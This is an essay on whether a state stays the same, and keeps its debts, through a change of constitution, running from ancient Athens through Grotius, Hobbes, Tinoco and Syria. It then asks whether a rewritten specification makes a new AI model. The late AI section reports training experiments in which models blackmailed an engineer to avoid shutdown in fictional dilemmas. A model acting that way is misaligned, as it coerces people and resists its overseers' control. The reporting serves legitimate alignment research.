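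The lender's conduct also matters. If he dealt with the only government there was and had no reason to suspect that it would spend the silver on mercenaries, it seems unfair for him to bear the loss. If he knew, he looks more like an accomplice, and his loan resembles what later lawyers call odious debt.

The democrats may also want to borrow again. Athenians took credit seriously. In *Against Phormio*, another speech from the Demosthenic collection, the speaker reminds the jurors that they had punished a man with death for taking out large additional loans and failing to hand over the securities to his creditors. In chapter 13 of Book III, Aristotle says that the rich base their claim to office partly on being generally more trustworthy in contracts, so a democracy that defaulted would have strengthened their case.

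Demosthenes appeals to Athens's reputation in *Against Leptines*, a speech of 355 BC attacking a law that cancelled the exemptions from public duties the city had granted to its benefactors. One benefactor was Leucon, who ruled a grain-exporting kingdom on the Black Sea, and the Athenians had inscribed their agreements with him on stone pillars. Demosthenes says it is much worse to repudiate the agreements while the pillars stand than to pull the pillars down, because anyone who wants to speak ill of Athens can point to the standing pillars as evidence.

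A concern for reputation gives the democrats a reason to pay, but it does not show that they owe anything. They could protect their reputation by paying thirty-five talents if other lenders thought that reasonable, and the concern would not apply if nobody else heard about the loan. Demosthenes has another argument that avoids this weakness. Athens had a law against cheating in the marketplace, and he thinks it disgraceful for a city to break in public affairs a rule it imposes on private traders.

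### The hundred talents

The Athenians had faced the lender's question half a century before Demosthenes spoke. In 403 BC the exiled democrats, led by Thrasybulus, held Piraeus, the port of Athens. The Thirty had withdrawn to Eleusis after their defeat, and the Ten governed the men who remained in the city. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, both the Thirty and the men in the city sent envoys to Sparta to ask for help, saying that the common people had revolted from the Spartans. Lysander, the Spartan commander who had won the war against Athens, thought he could starve Piraeus into surrender with a blockade by land and sea. With his support, the oligarchs got a loan of a hundred talents. He took command on land himself, and his brother Libys commanded the fleet.

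A talent was 6,000 drachmas, and a skilled workman earned roughly a drachma a day, so the loan equaled about 600,000 days' wages. The oligarchs got little for it. King Pausanias of Sparta, who was jealous of Lysander, brought a second army to Attica, fought the democrats briefly and then secretly encouraged both sides to negotiate. Sparta sent fifteen commissioners to help him reconcile the two sides, and the democrats returned to the city. Thrasybulus told the defeated party that their Spartan friends had handed them over to the people they had wronged, as men put a clog on a biting dog and give it to a keeper.

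Ancient writers disagree about who borrowed the money. Demosthenes, the *Constitution of the Athenians* and Plutarch's life of Lysander name the Thirty. Isocrates names those who had stayed in the city in *Areopagiticus*, a political pamphlet written as a speech in about 355 BC. The accounts may differ because, according to Xenophon, both groups had asked for help.

Aristotle's criterion is hard to apply here because three groups were running different parts of Attica when the oligarchs borrowed, and it is not obvious that any of them was the city. After the settlement, the oligarchs who moved to Eleusis governed themselves there until 401. If a debt follows the constitution of the borrower, the Spartans should perhaps have sought repayment from Eleusis.

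Sparta asked Athens to repay the loan, but Athens had unusually good reasons to refuse. The democrats had not benefited from the money, which had helped to pay for a blockade against them. Sparta could not claim to be an innocent lender, since it had joined the war on the borrowers' side. The democrats had taken over the city's property, but this was more like recovering a house from squatters who had damaged it than inheriting one. Isocrates says that the dockyards had cost the city at least a thousand talents and that the Thirty sold them off for three.

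The Athenians also had a written reason to refuse. Under the settlement recorded in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, each party had to repay separately whatever it had borrowed for the war, which implies that the democrats had borrowed too. Since Spartan commissioners had helped arrange the settlement, Sparta had arguably accepted this rule. But Xenophon does not mention debts in his shorter summary of the terms, so it is hard to be sure what the Spartans had agreed to.

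When the assembly met to discuss the debt, many speakers wanted the men who had borrowed the money to repay it. Isocrates reports their argument that it was unfair to charge those who had suffered the siege. The people voted instead to repay the money from the public treasury.

The argument for making the borrowers pay is close to the one Aristotle gives to his democrats, that the tyrant and not the city took the money. But in the surviving accounts, the speakers disagree about which Athenians should bear the cost, and nobody argues that Athens owed nothing because it had become a different city, or that it had to pay because it was the same one. The accounts are brief and were written after the debate, so someone may have raised the question of identity without it being recorded.

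### Why the Athenians paid

According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the Athenians voted for repayment because they thought it a necessary first step towards restoring harmony. It contrasts them with democrats in other cities, who give up nothing of their own after a victory and usually redistribute the land.

The size of the debt per person makes his explanation plausible. If the 3,000 men on the oligarchs' roll had repaid the hundred talents alone, each would have owed an average of 200 drachmas, more than half a year's wages for a workman. Divided among perhaps 25,000 citizens, the debt came to 24 drachmas each. Many of the 3,000 were already thinking of leaving for Eleusis. The democratic politician Archinus was so anxious to keep them that he shortened the period for registering to leave. He also persuaded the Council to execute, without trial, a returned exile who had violated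 the amnesty. A bill for the whole loan would have given the defeated party another reason to leave.

Isocrates calls the vote the best and strongest proof of the people's fairness. He was in his thirties in 403 and appeals to the memories of his own generation, so he is the best placed of the three writers to know what happened. But he doesn't say what the Athenians were trying to achieve with the vote. He also had a reason to praise them, because he wanted to give the council of the Areopagus more power and had to convince his readers that he did not support oligarchy.

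The fairness he describes goes beyond paying what one owes, since he seems to allow that the opponents of payment had a case. Aristotle describes a similar virtue in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where an equitable person does not insist on his rights and takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. If that was the Athenians' motive, they paid without believing that they had to.

Demosthenes comes closest to calling the payment an obligation. In his account, some speakers said that the first sign of reconciliation should be to settle the debt jointly, which agrees with the *Constitution of the Athenians*. But he himself says that the people decided to pay their share so as not to break the agreement. He then tells the jurors that, to keep faith, "you" once paid money to people who had injured you, and asks how they can now break faith with their benefactors when keeping it would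 cost them nothing.

Demosthenes does not make clear which agreement he means. If he means the settlement between the parties, the *Constitution of the Athenians* contradicts him, because that settlement made each side responsible for its own loans and did not require joint payment. If he means the loan, he is assuming that a contract made by one party in a civil war bound the whole city, which the opponents of payment denied. Perhaps he means that making the oligarchs pay would have gone against the spirit of the reconciliation, but that is different from keeping faith with Sparta. His case against Leptines needed an example of Athenians honouring a promise at their own expense, so he had a reason to make this one look as simple as possible. He was born after 403, and he introduces the story with "they say".

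The Athenians most likely paid the debt for the sake of harmony. Two of the three writers mention this motive, and it fits the Athenians' other actions that year. Fear may also have played a part, since Sparta had recently defeated Athens and had kept a garrison on the Acropolis during the rule of the Thirty. None of the three writers mentions fear, but an Athenian orator had little to gain by reminding his audience of the defeat and the garrison.

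If the *Constitution of the Athenians* is right about the settlement, the restored democracy paid a debt that its own peace terms had assigned to someone else. This is poor evidence that a democracy must pay an oligarchy's debts, but it illustrates Aristotle's distinction. The opponents of payment were right that the whole city had not borrowed the money, and the assembly still found a reason to repay it. The work also contrasts Athens with other cities, which suggests that the repayment was exceptional and that the democrats in chapter 3, who refused to pay, were behaving more as Greeks expected.

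## Later answers: the same state under a new government

Thomas Aquinas seems to have thought that Aristotle would return to the question of unpaid debts. In his *Commentary on the Politics*, written between about 1270 and 1272, he says that whether it is just to honour the previous regime's agreements is another matter, "which will be discussed later". Aristotle doesn't say in the Greek that he will return to the question, and he never does. Aquinas stopped commenting partway through Book III, so his commentary doesn't address the omission.

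He stays close to Aristotle on identity. If the constitution changes while the territory and the men stay the same, he says, the city is the same only "materially". If it keeps its name, people are using one name for two different things, as English speakers use "bank" for a riverside and a business. He therefore identifies a city by the order of its constitution, and he draws no conclusion about debts.

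Aquinas's reply to the democrats raises a difficulty that Aristotle's did not. He says that if the city remains the same after a complete change of regime, a tyrant's acts are as much the city's as a democracy's, because each held power in the city at the time. But a few paragraphs later he says a city does not remain the same after such a change. His reply then never applies to the cases that prompted it, unless being materially the same is enough, and he doesn't say that it is.

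### Grotius: one body with several forms

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius answered Aristotle directly in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). In the chapter *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*, he asks when a people stops existing, because its rights end then too. Like Plutarch and Alfenus, he thinks a people can be the same after a hundred years even though every earlier member has died. He cites Aristotle's river in support, although Aristotle doubted that the comparison settled anything about the city.

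According to Grotius, a people lasts as long as its members share a civil life from which sovereign power arises. It can perish by losing its members, as when the sea drowns a whole nation, or by losing its form. His best example of a lost form is Capua, an Italian city. The Romans punished it by abolishing its senate, public council and magistrates and putting it under a prefect from Rome. The inhabitants remained, but they were now a crowd rather than a people. A people that emigrates together survives the move.

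Grotius therefore agrees with Aristotle that form matters more than material. He has to explain why Rome did not lose its form when it passed from kings to consuls and from consuls to emperors, and he takes up Aristotle's example of the Dorian and Phrygian modes. He replies that something people have put together can have several forms at once. An army, for example, has one form in its chain of command and another in its battle formation.

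In the Latin, one form of a state is its members' association in law and sovereign power, and the other is the relation between the part that rules and the part that obeys. The older English translation confuses this distinction by bringing in executive and judicial power. Students of politics look at the relation between rulers and ruled, while lawyers look at the association. When a democracy replaces an oligarchy, only the relation changes. The association continues, so the state still owes its debts.

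1. A people lasts as long as its members are associated in law and sovereign power.
2. When a republic becomes a monarchy, the people keeps the same rights and powers, though a king now exercises them as its head.
3. So it is the same people.
4. So it still owes what it borrowed as a republic.

Grotius supports the second step by pointing out that if an elected king dies and leaves no royal family, sovereignty returns to the people. This is fairly good evidence that such a king held the people's power and not a separate one of his own. It is weaker evidence about a ruler who took power by force, the case Aristotle's democrats complained of.

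Grotius has a different rule for that case, in chapter 14 of the same book. A usurper's contracts do not bind the people, because he had no right to bind them, but the people must pay to the extent that the contract enriched them. If the oligarchs who borrowed the fifty talents were usurpers, the lender could fail to recover the thirty they spent on mercenaries, even if he proved that the city was still the same.

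Grotius also says that Aristotle saw the difference between the two forms, and left the question of debts to another science to avoid straying from his subject. This credits Aristotle with more than he wrote. He says only that the question is another discussion, and he doesn't mention lawyers. Aristotle separated the city's identity from its debts, whereas Grotius makes the debts follow its identity in the legal sense.

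One of his examples undermines his argument. He says that a king takes the seat his people used to have in assemblies of states, as Philip of Macedon took the place of the Phocians in the council that oversaw Delphi. But the Phocians had not made Philip their king. The council transferred their votes to him after he defeated them. Like an heir who gets a house, Philip got the seat without being the same party as its previous holder.

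### Hobbes and Pufendorf on how a state begins

Thomas Hobbes discusses the identity of cities in *De Corpore* (1655), in a passage often reprinted as *The Ship of Theseus*. He denies that either matter alone or form alone can determine identity in every case. If matter alone did, a city that repeals a law would not be the city that passed it, which he says would "confound all civil rights". If form alone did, a ship whose planks had all been replaced would be the same ship as one rebuilt from its old planks in the same order.

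Hobbes thinks that whether something is still the same depends on the name we use for it when we ask. Water is the same if its matter is the same, but a river is the same if it flows from the same source. A city is the same if its acts "proceed continually from the same institution", even if its members change.

Hobbes does not mention debts in this passage, and what happens to them depends on what he means by "institution". In *Leviathan* (1651), people institute a commonwealth by agreeing with one another to let one man or one assembly act for them all. If an assembly with sovereign power votes to hand it to a king, the king's acts can still be traced to the original agreement, and the debts presumably continue. If rebels destroy the sovereign and order collapses, Hobbes thinks the commonwealth has dissolved and its members must institute another, in which case the borrower would no longer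 exist.

Hobbes's account therefore helps lenders less than it first appears to. In the example of the fifty talents, the poor drove the ruling families out, so the democracy may well rest on a new institution. If the families had resigned peacefully, the debt would have survived. A rule that cancels debts only when a revolt is violent enough is hard to defend, though Hobbes was not proposing a rule about debts.

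The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf avoids this result in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*, first published in Latin in 1672. He criticises Hobbes for recognising only one founding covenant. In Pufendorf's account, people first covenant to unite as one body, then decree a form of government, and then make a second covenant, with the rulers. A revolution can undo the decree and the second covenant without undoing the first.

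That explains why he holds, in Book VIII, chapter 12, that the people remain the same when the form of the commonwealth changes, and that the change does not discharge its debts. He identifies a people by its union and reaches the same result as Grotius. Like Grotius, he treats the acts of a usurper as a further question. He ends the chapter with the ways in which a people's matter or form may be destroyed, which keeps Aristotle's vocabulary, but the form now belongs to the people rather than to the constitution.

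The first covenant is the weak point, because few peoples have ever made one and it isn't clear how anyone could tell whether a revolution had left it intact. When the Athenian oligarchs moved to Eleusis in 403 BC, they arguably withdrew from the union as well as from the government.

### The state and its government

International lawyers divide what Aristotle called the city into the *state* and the *government*. The state is a lasting legal person that owns property, makes treaties and owes money, and the government is whoever acts for it at the time. John Bassett Moore, an American authority on international law, wrote that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". He noted that the French kings after Napoleon had compensated foreigners, as far as they could, for losses Napoleon's government had caused.

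This rule answers the lender's question, but it doesn't refute Aristotle. Lawyers can treat the oligarchy's city and the democracy's city as one debtor whether or not a philosopher would count them as one city, just as they can treat a company as a person.

The Bolsheviks rejected the rule. In 1918 they repudiated the tsar's debts, and at a conference in Genoa in 1922 they argued that governments born of revolution need not respect the obligations of fallen ones. They quoted the French revolutionaries of 1792, who had said that the treaties of tyrants do not bind sovereign peoples. Their argument resembled that of Aristotle's democrats. Western governments did not accept the argument, and in 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle old claims, a small part of what French bondholders had lost.

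### The Tinoco arbitration

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to remove the president. He then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259 and replaced the constitution of 1871 with a new one. He governed for about two years without serious resistance. By the summer of 1919 rebels had invaded the north and the government was short of money. The treasury deposited a million colones in irregular notes at the Royal Bank of Canada, which agreed to keep the notes out of circulation, and began to draw on the account. Tinoco left for Europe in August, and his government fell in September.

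The restored government went back to the old constitution. In August 1920 its congress overrode the president's veto to enact a law annulling Tinoco's contracts and the notes. The bank, which had circulated two of the thousand-colón notes, wanted payment for the other 998. Britain took up the bank's claim and that of a British company with an oil concession from Tinoco's time. Both sides accepted William Howard Taft, chief justice and former president of the United States, as sole arbitrator, and he gave his award in October 1923. The United Nations has republished it as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*.

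Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had violated the constitution of 1871 and so could not bind the country. Taft thought this would make it impossible for any revolution to establish a government, since no revolution obeys the constitution it overthrows. He asked instead whether Tinoco had really been in control, with no rival claiming to govern in his place, and found that he had. Twenty states had recognised Tinoco. The United States and its allies had refused mainly because of how he took power, so their refusal was no evidence that he lacked control. Taft wrote that after a revolution the same government continues internationally, "but not the internal law of its being". He must mean by "government" roughly what Moore meant by the nation. Aristotle would have said that a city becomes a different city when the internal law of its being changes.

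Taft's test would have helped the Athenians against Sparta. The oligarchs who borrowed the hundred talents had armed rivals in Piraeus, so a modern arbitrator might have found that nobody could borrow on behalf of Athens.

Costa Rica was therefore open to claims on Tinoco's contracts, but the bank still lost. The treasury had used 900,000 of the million colones to buy $200,000. On 2 August 1919, shortly before Tinoco left, it wrote two cheques for $100,000 each. One was for Tinoco's expenses as head of state on his trip abroad. The other paid his brother José Joaquín, as the country's envoy to Italy, four years' salary and office costs in advance. Taft held that the bank had to show it had supplied money for the government's legitimate use. The bank had known that Tinoco would live on the money in exile, so it could not recover from Costa Rica what it had really paid to him and his family.

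Costa Rica held a mortgage connected with the brother's $100,000. According to a digest of the award in Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988), Taft still gave the bank the benefit of this mortgage, ruling that a government that denied owing the money had no just claim to the mortgage.

The oil company lost for a different reason. Under Tinoco's own constitution, the tax exemptions in its concession needed the approval of the whole congress, and only one chamber had approved them. Taft asked throughout whether a claim would have been valid against Tinoco's government while it lasted. The change of constitution in 1919 did not release Costa Rica from its obligations or improve the claimants' position.

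### Odious debt and the common advantage

The main exception to the rule comes from Alexander Nahum Sack, a Russian jurist in exile, who published a treatise in French in 1927 on what happens to public debts when states are transformed. Sack believed that debts normally survive a revolution, and he wanted to identify the few that do not.

His central case is a despotic government that borrows to strengthen itself and suppress the population, not to serve the needs or interests of the state. He calls such a debt "odious". It is the regime's personal debt and lapses when the regime falls. Lenders who knew the purpose of the loan have committed a hostile act against the people and can't expect them to repay it.

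Sack also proposed that the new government should have to prove to an international tribunal that the purpose of the loan was odious and clearly against the population's interests, and that the creditors knew this when they lent. The creditors could then recover any part of the money that they showed had gone to legitimate needs. Scholars dispute whether the borrower has to be a despot, because Sack describes despotic debts but does not include despotism among the things the new government must prove.

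Sack's argument requires the state to remain the same after a revolution, since otherwise there would be no general rule that its debts survive, and so nothing for odious debts to be an exception to. He denies that the state itself ever took on the odious debts. Aristotle's democrats had said nearly the same of the tyrant's contracts, and they too appealed to the common advantage.

But Aristotle's reply to them does not work against Sack, who judges individual loans rather than whole governments. Under his doctrine, even a usurper's loan may bind the state if the lender was innocent, however the usurper spends the money. An assembly that invoked the doctrine would also have to accept that it applies to the assembly's own loans.

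The doctrine is hard to apply. A dictator who borrows for schools can move the taxes he would have spent on them to his secret police, so a tribunal can learn very little from the purpose written in the loan agreement. Rulers and their opponents will also disagree about the common advantage, as they did in Aristotle's day. Probably for these reasons, the doctrine has had more influence in negotiations than in court.

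Supporters often cite Tinoco as a precedent. But Taft decided the case four years before Sack's treatise, and he didn't ask whether Tinoco was a despot. He ruled on the narrower ground that the bank knew the money was for private use. A case he discussed in passing is a closer precedent. In 1849 an American named Jarvis supplied a ship and arms for José Antonio Páez's failed revolt in Venezuela. Páez came to power in 1861, and two years later, as his government was collapsing, he issued Jarvis state bonds to repay him. Taft agreed with the earlier ruling against Jarvis. He said the debt, if it was one at all, was Páez's own, even though Venezuela had remained the same state and Páez was governing it when he issued the bonds.

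### Fleming's three questions

Philosophers have studied this less than lawyers have. The political theorist Sean Fleming says in an interview, *Why the Leviathan needs a leash*, that Aristotle was the first to ask how a state can persist through changes in its territory, members and institutions, and that the question still has no good answer. In his book *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), he looks for one in Hobbes's idea that the state is an "artificial person", which acts only through people who represent it.

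Fleming divides the subject into three questions: whether an act was the state's or only some individual's (attribution), whether the state that acted still exists (identity), and which people should bear the burden of what the state owes (distribution). In another interview he asks whether, when a dictator borrows money, the debt belongs to the state or to the dictator alone. That is a question of attribution, and it would arise even if nobody doubted that the state was the same.

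This division between attribution, identity and distribution fits the ancient material well. Aristotle's democrats raise a question of attribution, whether an act was the city's or only its ruler's, and he turns from it to whether the city is still the same city. The Athenian assembly that voted to repay Sparta had argued about distribution, or who should bear the debt. Odious debt is a question of attribution, so Sack could set aside the question of identity.

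Fleming bases a state's identity on unity and continuity. If continuity means an unbroken line of people entitled to act for the state, a lawful change of constitution doesn't break it. Revolutions are harder cases, as they are for Hobbes, because the new rulers usually deny that they got their authority from the old ones. Even so, they commonly claim to speak for the same state, at least so that they can keep its embassies and bank accounts.

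In an online colloquium of Hobbes scholars on the book, Philippe Crignon's *Crignon on Leviathan on a Leash* concentrates on attribution and argues that Fleming goes beyond Hobbes by adding three significant claims of his own. Fleming surely had to depart from Hobbes somewhere. For Hobbes, subjects authorise everything their sovereign does, so a sovereign who borrowed to buy instruments of torture would bind them as firmly as one who borrowed to buy grain. A theory that can treat a dictator's loan as his personal debt has to limit what a ruler may do in the state's name, and those limits will look much like a requirement to serve the common advantage.

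### Syria's debts to Iran

Syria became a test of these ideas on 8 December 2024, when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad. Iran had supported him throughout the civil war, sending commanders and militias to fight on his side. It also opened credit lines for him of $1 billion and $3.6 billion in 2013 and another $1 billion in 2015, much of it for fuel and other imports. In 2020 an Iranian politician, Heshmatollah Falahatpisheh, put Iran's total spending in Syria at $20 billion to $30 billion, and later reports gave figures as high as $50 billion.

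Within days of Assad's fall, Esmaeil Baghaei, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, called the largest figures exaggerated and said that whatever Syria owed would pass to its new rulers under the principle of state succession. That principle was a natural choice but the wrong one, because it covers cases in which one state replaces another, as when Czechoslovakia split in two. In Syria only the government had changed, so by Moore's rule Syria still owed the debts and they did not need to pass to anyone.

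Syria's new foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said in January 2025 that the country had inherited about $30 billion of debt to Iran and Russia. Syrian media reported that the new authorities were preparing to claim $300 billion in war damages from Iran. Such a claim, like the inherited debt, assumes that Syria is still the same state, because the damage was done while Assad was in power.

Under Sack's conditions, the new government would have a good case against part of the debt. Few would deny that Assad was a despot, and Iran could hardly claim ignorance of his actions, since its own forces were helping him. But some of the credit paid for fuel that ordinary Syrians used, and Iran could ask a tribunal to separate that part. By the end of 2025 the two countries had announced no settlement, and neither had taken the debt to a tribunal.

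Syria treated other creditors differently. It owed the World Bank about $15.5 million in arrears, which Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid in May 2025 so that the bank could work in the country again. The next month the bank approved a $146 million grant to repair the electricity network. In October President Ahmed al-Sharaa told Vladimir Putin in Moscow that Syria would respect its past agreements with Russia, although Russian aircraft had bombed his forces for years.

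## Does a rewritten specification make a new AI system?

Lawyers can say that Syria remained the same state when its government fell because they largely agree on what a state is. There is no similar agreement about what an AI system is, and developers revise AI systems far more often than citizens revise constitutions. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its list of separate principles for Claude's behavior with a new document, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain at length why Claude should act in certain ways, and they expect to revise the text again.

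If a city becomes a different city when its constitution changes in kind, perhaps a model becomes a different model when its developer rewrites its specification. "Specification" is a safer word for such a document than "constitution", because Aristotle did not mean a document by "constitution".

A specification affects a model mainly through training. A language model first learns to predict a vast quantity of text, which gives useful initial values to its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. The developer then trains it further. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic does this in *Teaching Claude Why*. The model learns from documents about the specification and stories about AIs that follow it, then from sample conversations, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards its better answers. Claude models write many kinds of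 this material, using the specification as a guide. Each step changes the weights, so the specification still influences the model even if nobody shows it the document again. Mor, Abend and colleagues complain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the specification explains little of this.

### Weights as citizens

The weights are the obvious counterpart of a city's citizens. A developer moves a model to another computer by copying its weights, and the model cannot answer anything without them. The counterpart of the constitution would then be whatever organises the model's responses.

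The match is imperfect. People exist before their city gives them offices, but a single weight is only a number, with no character of its own to carry from one model to another. The weights are also already an arrangement. Before training, the developer decides how many numbers there will be and how the program combines them. Training then sets their values, so one could call the empty places the matter and the values the form. Aristotle can allow for this, because the same thing can be form in one relation and matter in another, as bricks are shaped clay and also the material of a house.

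The comparison with a chorus is harder to apply to AI systems. Aristotle could point to the same men singing in a tragedy and then in a comedy, because a trainer can teach singers a new play without replacing them. But training a model consists of changing its weights, so if a retrained model seems to be a different one, its new material might explain this just as well as its new form. Singers also change when they learn new songs, but we can tell that they are the same men without referring to the chorus. We have no comparable way to tell whether a set of weights is still the same set after its values change.

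Instructions are a better parallel than retraining. Mor and colleagues quote a passage of the specification in which Anthropic allows businesses to give Claude a different name and personality, but not to make it abandon its core principles. The same weights can therefore answer as a cheerful shop assistant on one website and a stern tutor on another, much as the same men sang in two choruses. But a business that writes such instructions hasn't rewritten the specification, so the comparison works best for changes too shallow to correspond to a revolution.

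### The text, the dispositions and the rules of deployment

A model's form might be the published specification, the dispositions that training produced, or the rules under which people use the model.

The published text is easy to check because anyone can compare two versions and see when one replaced the other. Askell and colleagues also give it great authority, since whatever document has this role at a given time overrides any conflicting guidance.

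But a written constitution may not be the one in force. In Athens in 411 BC, for example, the Five Thousand were sovereign only on paper. Aristotle's definition, applied to AI models, supports the following argument.

1. A constitution is the actual arrangement of a city's offices, whatever its written laws may be.
2. The counterpart in a model is whatever actually determines how it responds, including whose instructions prevail when they conflict.
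3. A specification that training has not instilled does not determine how the model responds.
4. So a specification that training has not instilled is not yet the model's constitution.

The second step is the weakest, because it rests on a comparison and doesn't follow from Aristotle's definition. Still, Anthropic's explanation of the word "constitution" supports it. Askell and colleagues first describe a constitution as a document that creates something and often gives it a purpose. They then say that the sense they want is closer to what "constitutes" Claude, as a person's constitution is that person's fundamental nature and composition. This sense is closer to Aristotle's than the legal one is, and a text alone can't satisfy it, because describing a nature doesn't by itself produce it. Anthropic accepts that there is a "gap between intention and reality" and says that Claude may not always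 behave as the specification recommends.

Kutasov and colleagues measured part of this gap by testing models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on cases like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed the engineer. In situations unlike its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. It had learned to behave well in one kind of case but had not acquired the general disposition that the specification describes.

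Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model might memorise the specification and recite it without acting on it. Their results are fairly reassuring, since the models that recalled the document better also tended to do better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". A foreigner who has studied Athens might similarly describe what Athenians believe and then give a different opinion as his own.

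Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. It reported that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a rewritten specification may serve as a model's constitution only in some situations. Aristotle would recognise the problem, since he knew of cities that mixed democratic and oligarchic institutions.

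The dispositions that training produced are therefore a better candidate than the text, but they are harder to observe. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its output may learn less about why it acts as it does. A citizen could see who sat in the assembly, but a developer has to infer a model's dispositions from tests that may leave out the situations that matter.

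The rules of deployment look most like offices. They determine who may give the model instructions, which tools it can use, who monitors it and who may retrain it or turn it off. A company could require human approval for every payment an assistant makes, then later let it control the bank account by itself. The weights, the specification and the dispositions would stay the same, but the assistant would have a new power. If these rules are the system's constitution, transferring the final say from the developer to the user would come closest to replacing an oligarchy with a democracy, though deciding where to draw the line would be as hard as it is for cities.

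What an agent has stored during use can matter as well. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave a small OpenAI model a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. While the second description was in force, the agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the answers to five business problems for the decisive style. The average was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the change had survived:

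(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment was small and used one judge, but it is a clear example of restoring a text without restoring the behaviour that went with it, even though the weights never changed.

The best candidate depends on what we are asking about. For the identity of a *model*, dispositions seem the best choice, because a model has them wherever it runs. For an agent with a job, a memory and a bank account, the rules of deployment may matter just as much. Tallam notes that editing a self-description changes an instruction, whereas editing the weights changes the interpreter of the instruction. Aristotle didn't need this distinction for the chorus, but it would have helped him with the city, where new laws also depend on the people who apply them.

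### Four cases

Under a form-based criterion, a model remains the same as long as its dispositions remain the same in kind. A weights-based criterion requires identical weights. A lineage-based criterion requires only an unbroken series of versions, each developed from the one before. It treats a model the way Aristotle says people treat a river, which they call the same even though its water keeps changing.

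| Weights | Specification | Example | Form-based verdict | Weights-based verdict | Lineage-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A developer moves a model to new computers | Same | Same | Same |
| Same | Different | A developer publishes a new specification but has not yet retrained the model | Same, unless its behaviour changes | Same | Same |
| Different | Same | A developer retrains a model on the specification it already had | Same, if its dispositions remain the same in kind | Different | Same |
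| Different | Different | A developer trains the next model on a rewritten specification | Different, if the dispositions differ in kind | Different | Same |

All three criteria give the same result for the move to new computers. But if the developer leaves the old computers running, there are two copies with the same weights and dispositions. None of the criteria, as stated, settles whether these are one system running in two places, as musicians in Athens and Thebes can play the same scale, or two systems of the same kind.

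In the second case, the text of the specification changes but the model's dispositions do not. If the published specification were the form, publishing a new one would create a different model even though the weights and answers stayed the same, which is hard to believe. The answer is less certain if the developer also puts the new document in the model's standing instructions, because the model's behaviour may then change without any change to its weights.

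In the third case, the weights-based criterion looks too strict. A developer who corrects a model's tendency to miscount letters changes some of its weights and so, on this criterion, makes a new model. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) makes a similar objection to the view that an artefact stays the same only if its physical make-up does, because then no artefact could survive any physical change.

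But the form-based criterion has a problem here too. Anthropic released its specification for anyone to use for any purpose, so a rival company could train a model on it. If the training worked perfectly, the rival's model would have the same form as Claude, and by the form-based criterion they would be one model. This is the same difficulty as with Athens and Syracuse. Something besides form has to distinguish the two models, and their different lineages are an obvious candidate.

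In the fourth case, the ordinary one, a developer releases a new model with a new specification. It is the least informative case for testing Aristotle's argument because the weights and the specification change together. Someone who thinks the new model is a different system can't tell from this case which change made it so.

The lineage-based criterion gives the same verdict for every case in the table, which suits people who say that "Claude" has improved since last year. But a lineage can branch. A developer can make two models from one, train them on opposite specifications and sell both, and these would plainly be different models despite their shared lineage. Athens came close to branching in this way in 411 BC, when the sailors at Samos and the oligarchs in the city each claimed to be Athens. It is also unclear what keeps a lineage unbroken. A new model may start from the old one's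 weights, or it may be trained from scratch on conversations the old one wrote, which looks more like teaching than descent.

The form-based criterion, with dispositions as the form, is closest to Aristotle's. If his "above all" lets other things count too, he can use lineage to separate Claude from the rival's copy. On this criterion, a rewritten specification makes a new model only if training on it produces dispositions of a different kind, which many revisions would not do.

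### Current proposals

Other writers have proposed criteria for the identity of AI systems without basing them on the identity of cities. Ferrario identifies a system by what people rely on it to do. On his account, an earlier and a later system are the same if they meet three conditions.

1. They have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk.
2. They have the same "trustworthiness profile", the set of commitments that the system has to meet, such as keeping its accuracy above 90%.
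3. They have the same overall level of trustworthiness, which depends on how well they meet those commitments.

Ferrario imagines a company that runs a question-answering assistant in one country and starts a second one elsewhere, retrained on local material, with new filters and an added commitment about user safety. The chief executive calls the second assistant another version of the first, but the engineers think it is a separate system. Ferrario's criterion supports the engineers' view because the two assistants have different profiles. For the same reason, adding or removing a major commitment in a specification would probably make a new system. Like Aristotle, Ferrario also considers whether the system keeps its written commitments.

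Some of his results suggest sameness in kind rather than numerical sameness. He counts two parcel-sorting machines in one warehouse, with different software, as identical "as sorting robots" if they have the same function, profile and level of trustworthiness. This is reasonable, but they are still two machines, since repairing one does not repair the other.

Ferrario also discusses a fitness app whose advice deteriorates because of a bug. Engineers replace the underlying model, and the app returns to its original level of trustworthiness. He concludes that the original app did not persist, just as he thinks a watch that is taken apart and reassembled is a different watch. Yet the app before the fault and the app after the repair meet all three conditions. He says the criterion relies on a continuous path between the two times, which may exclude the app, but the formula compares only the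 beginning and the end. The same question arises for Athens, which restored its democracy in 403 BC, and Ferrario would presumably call the restored democracy a new city.

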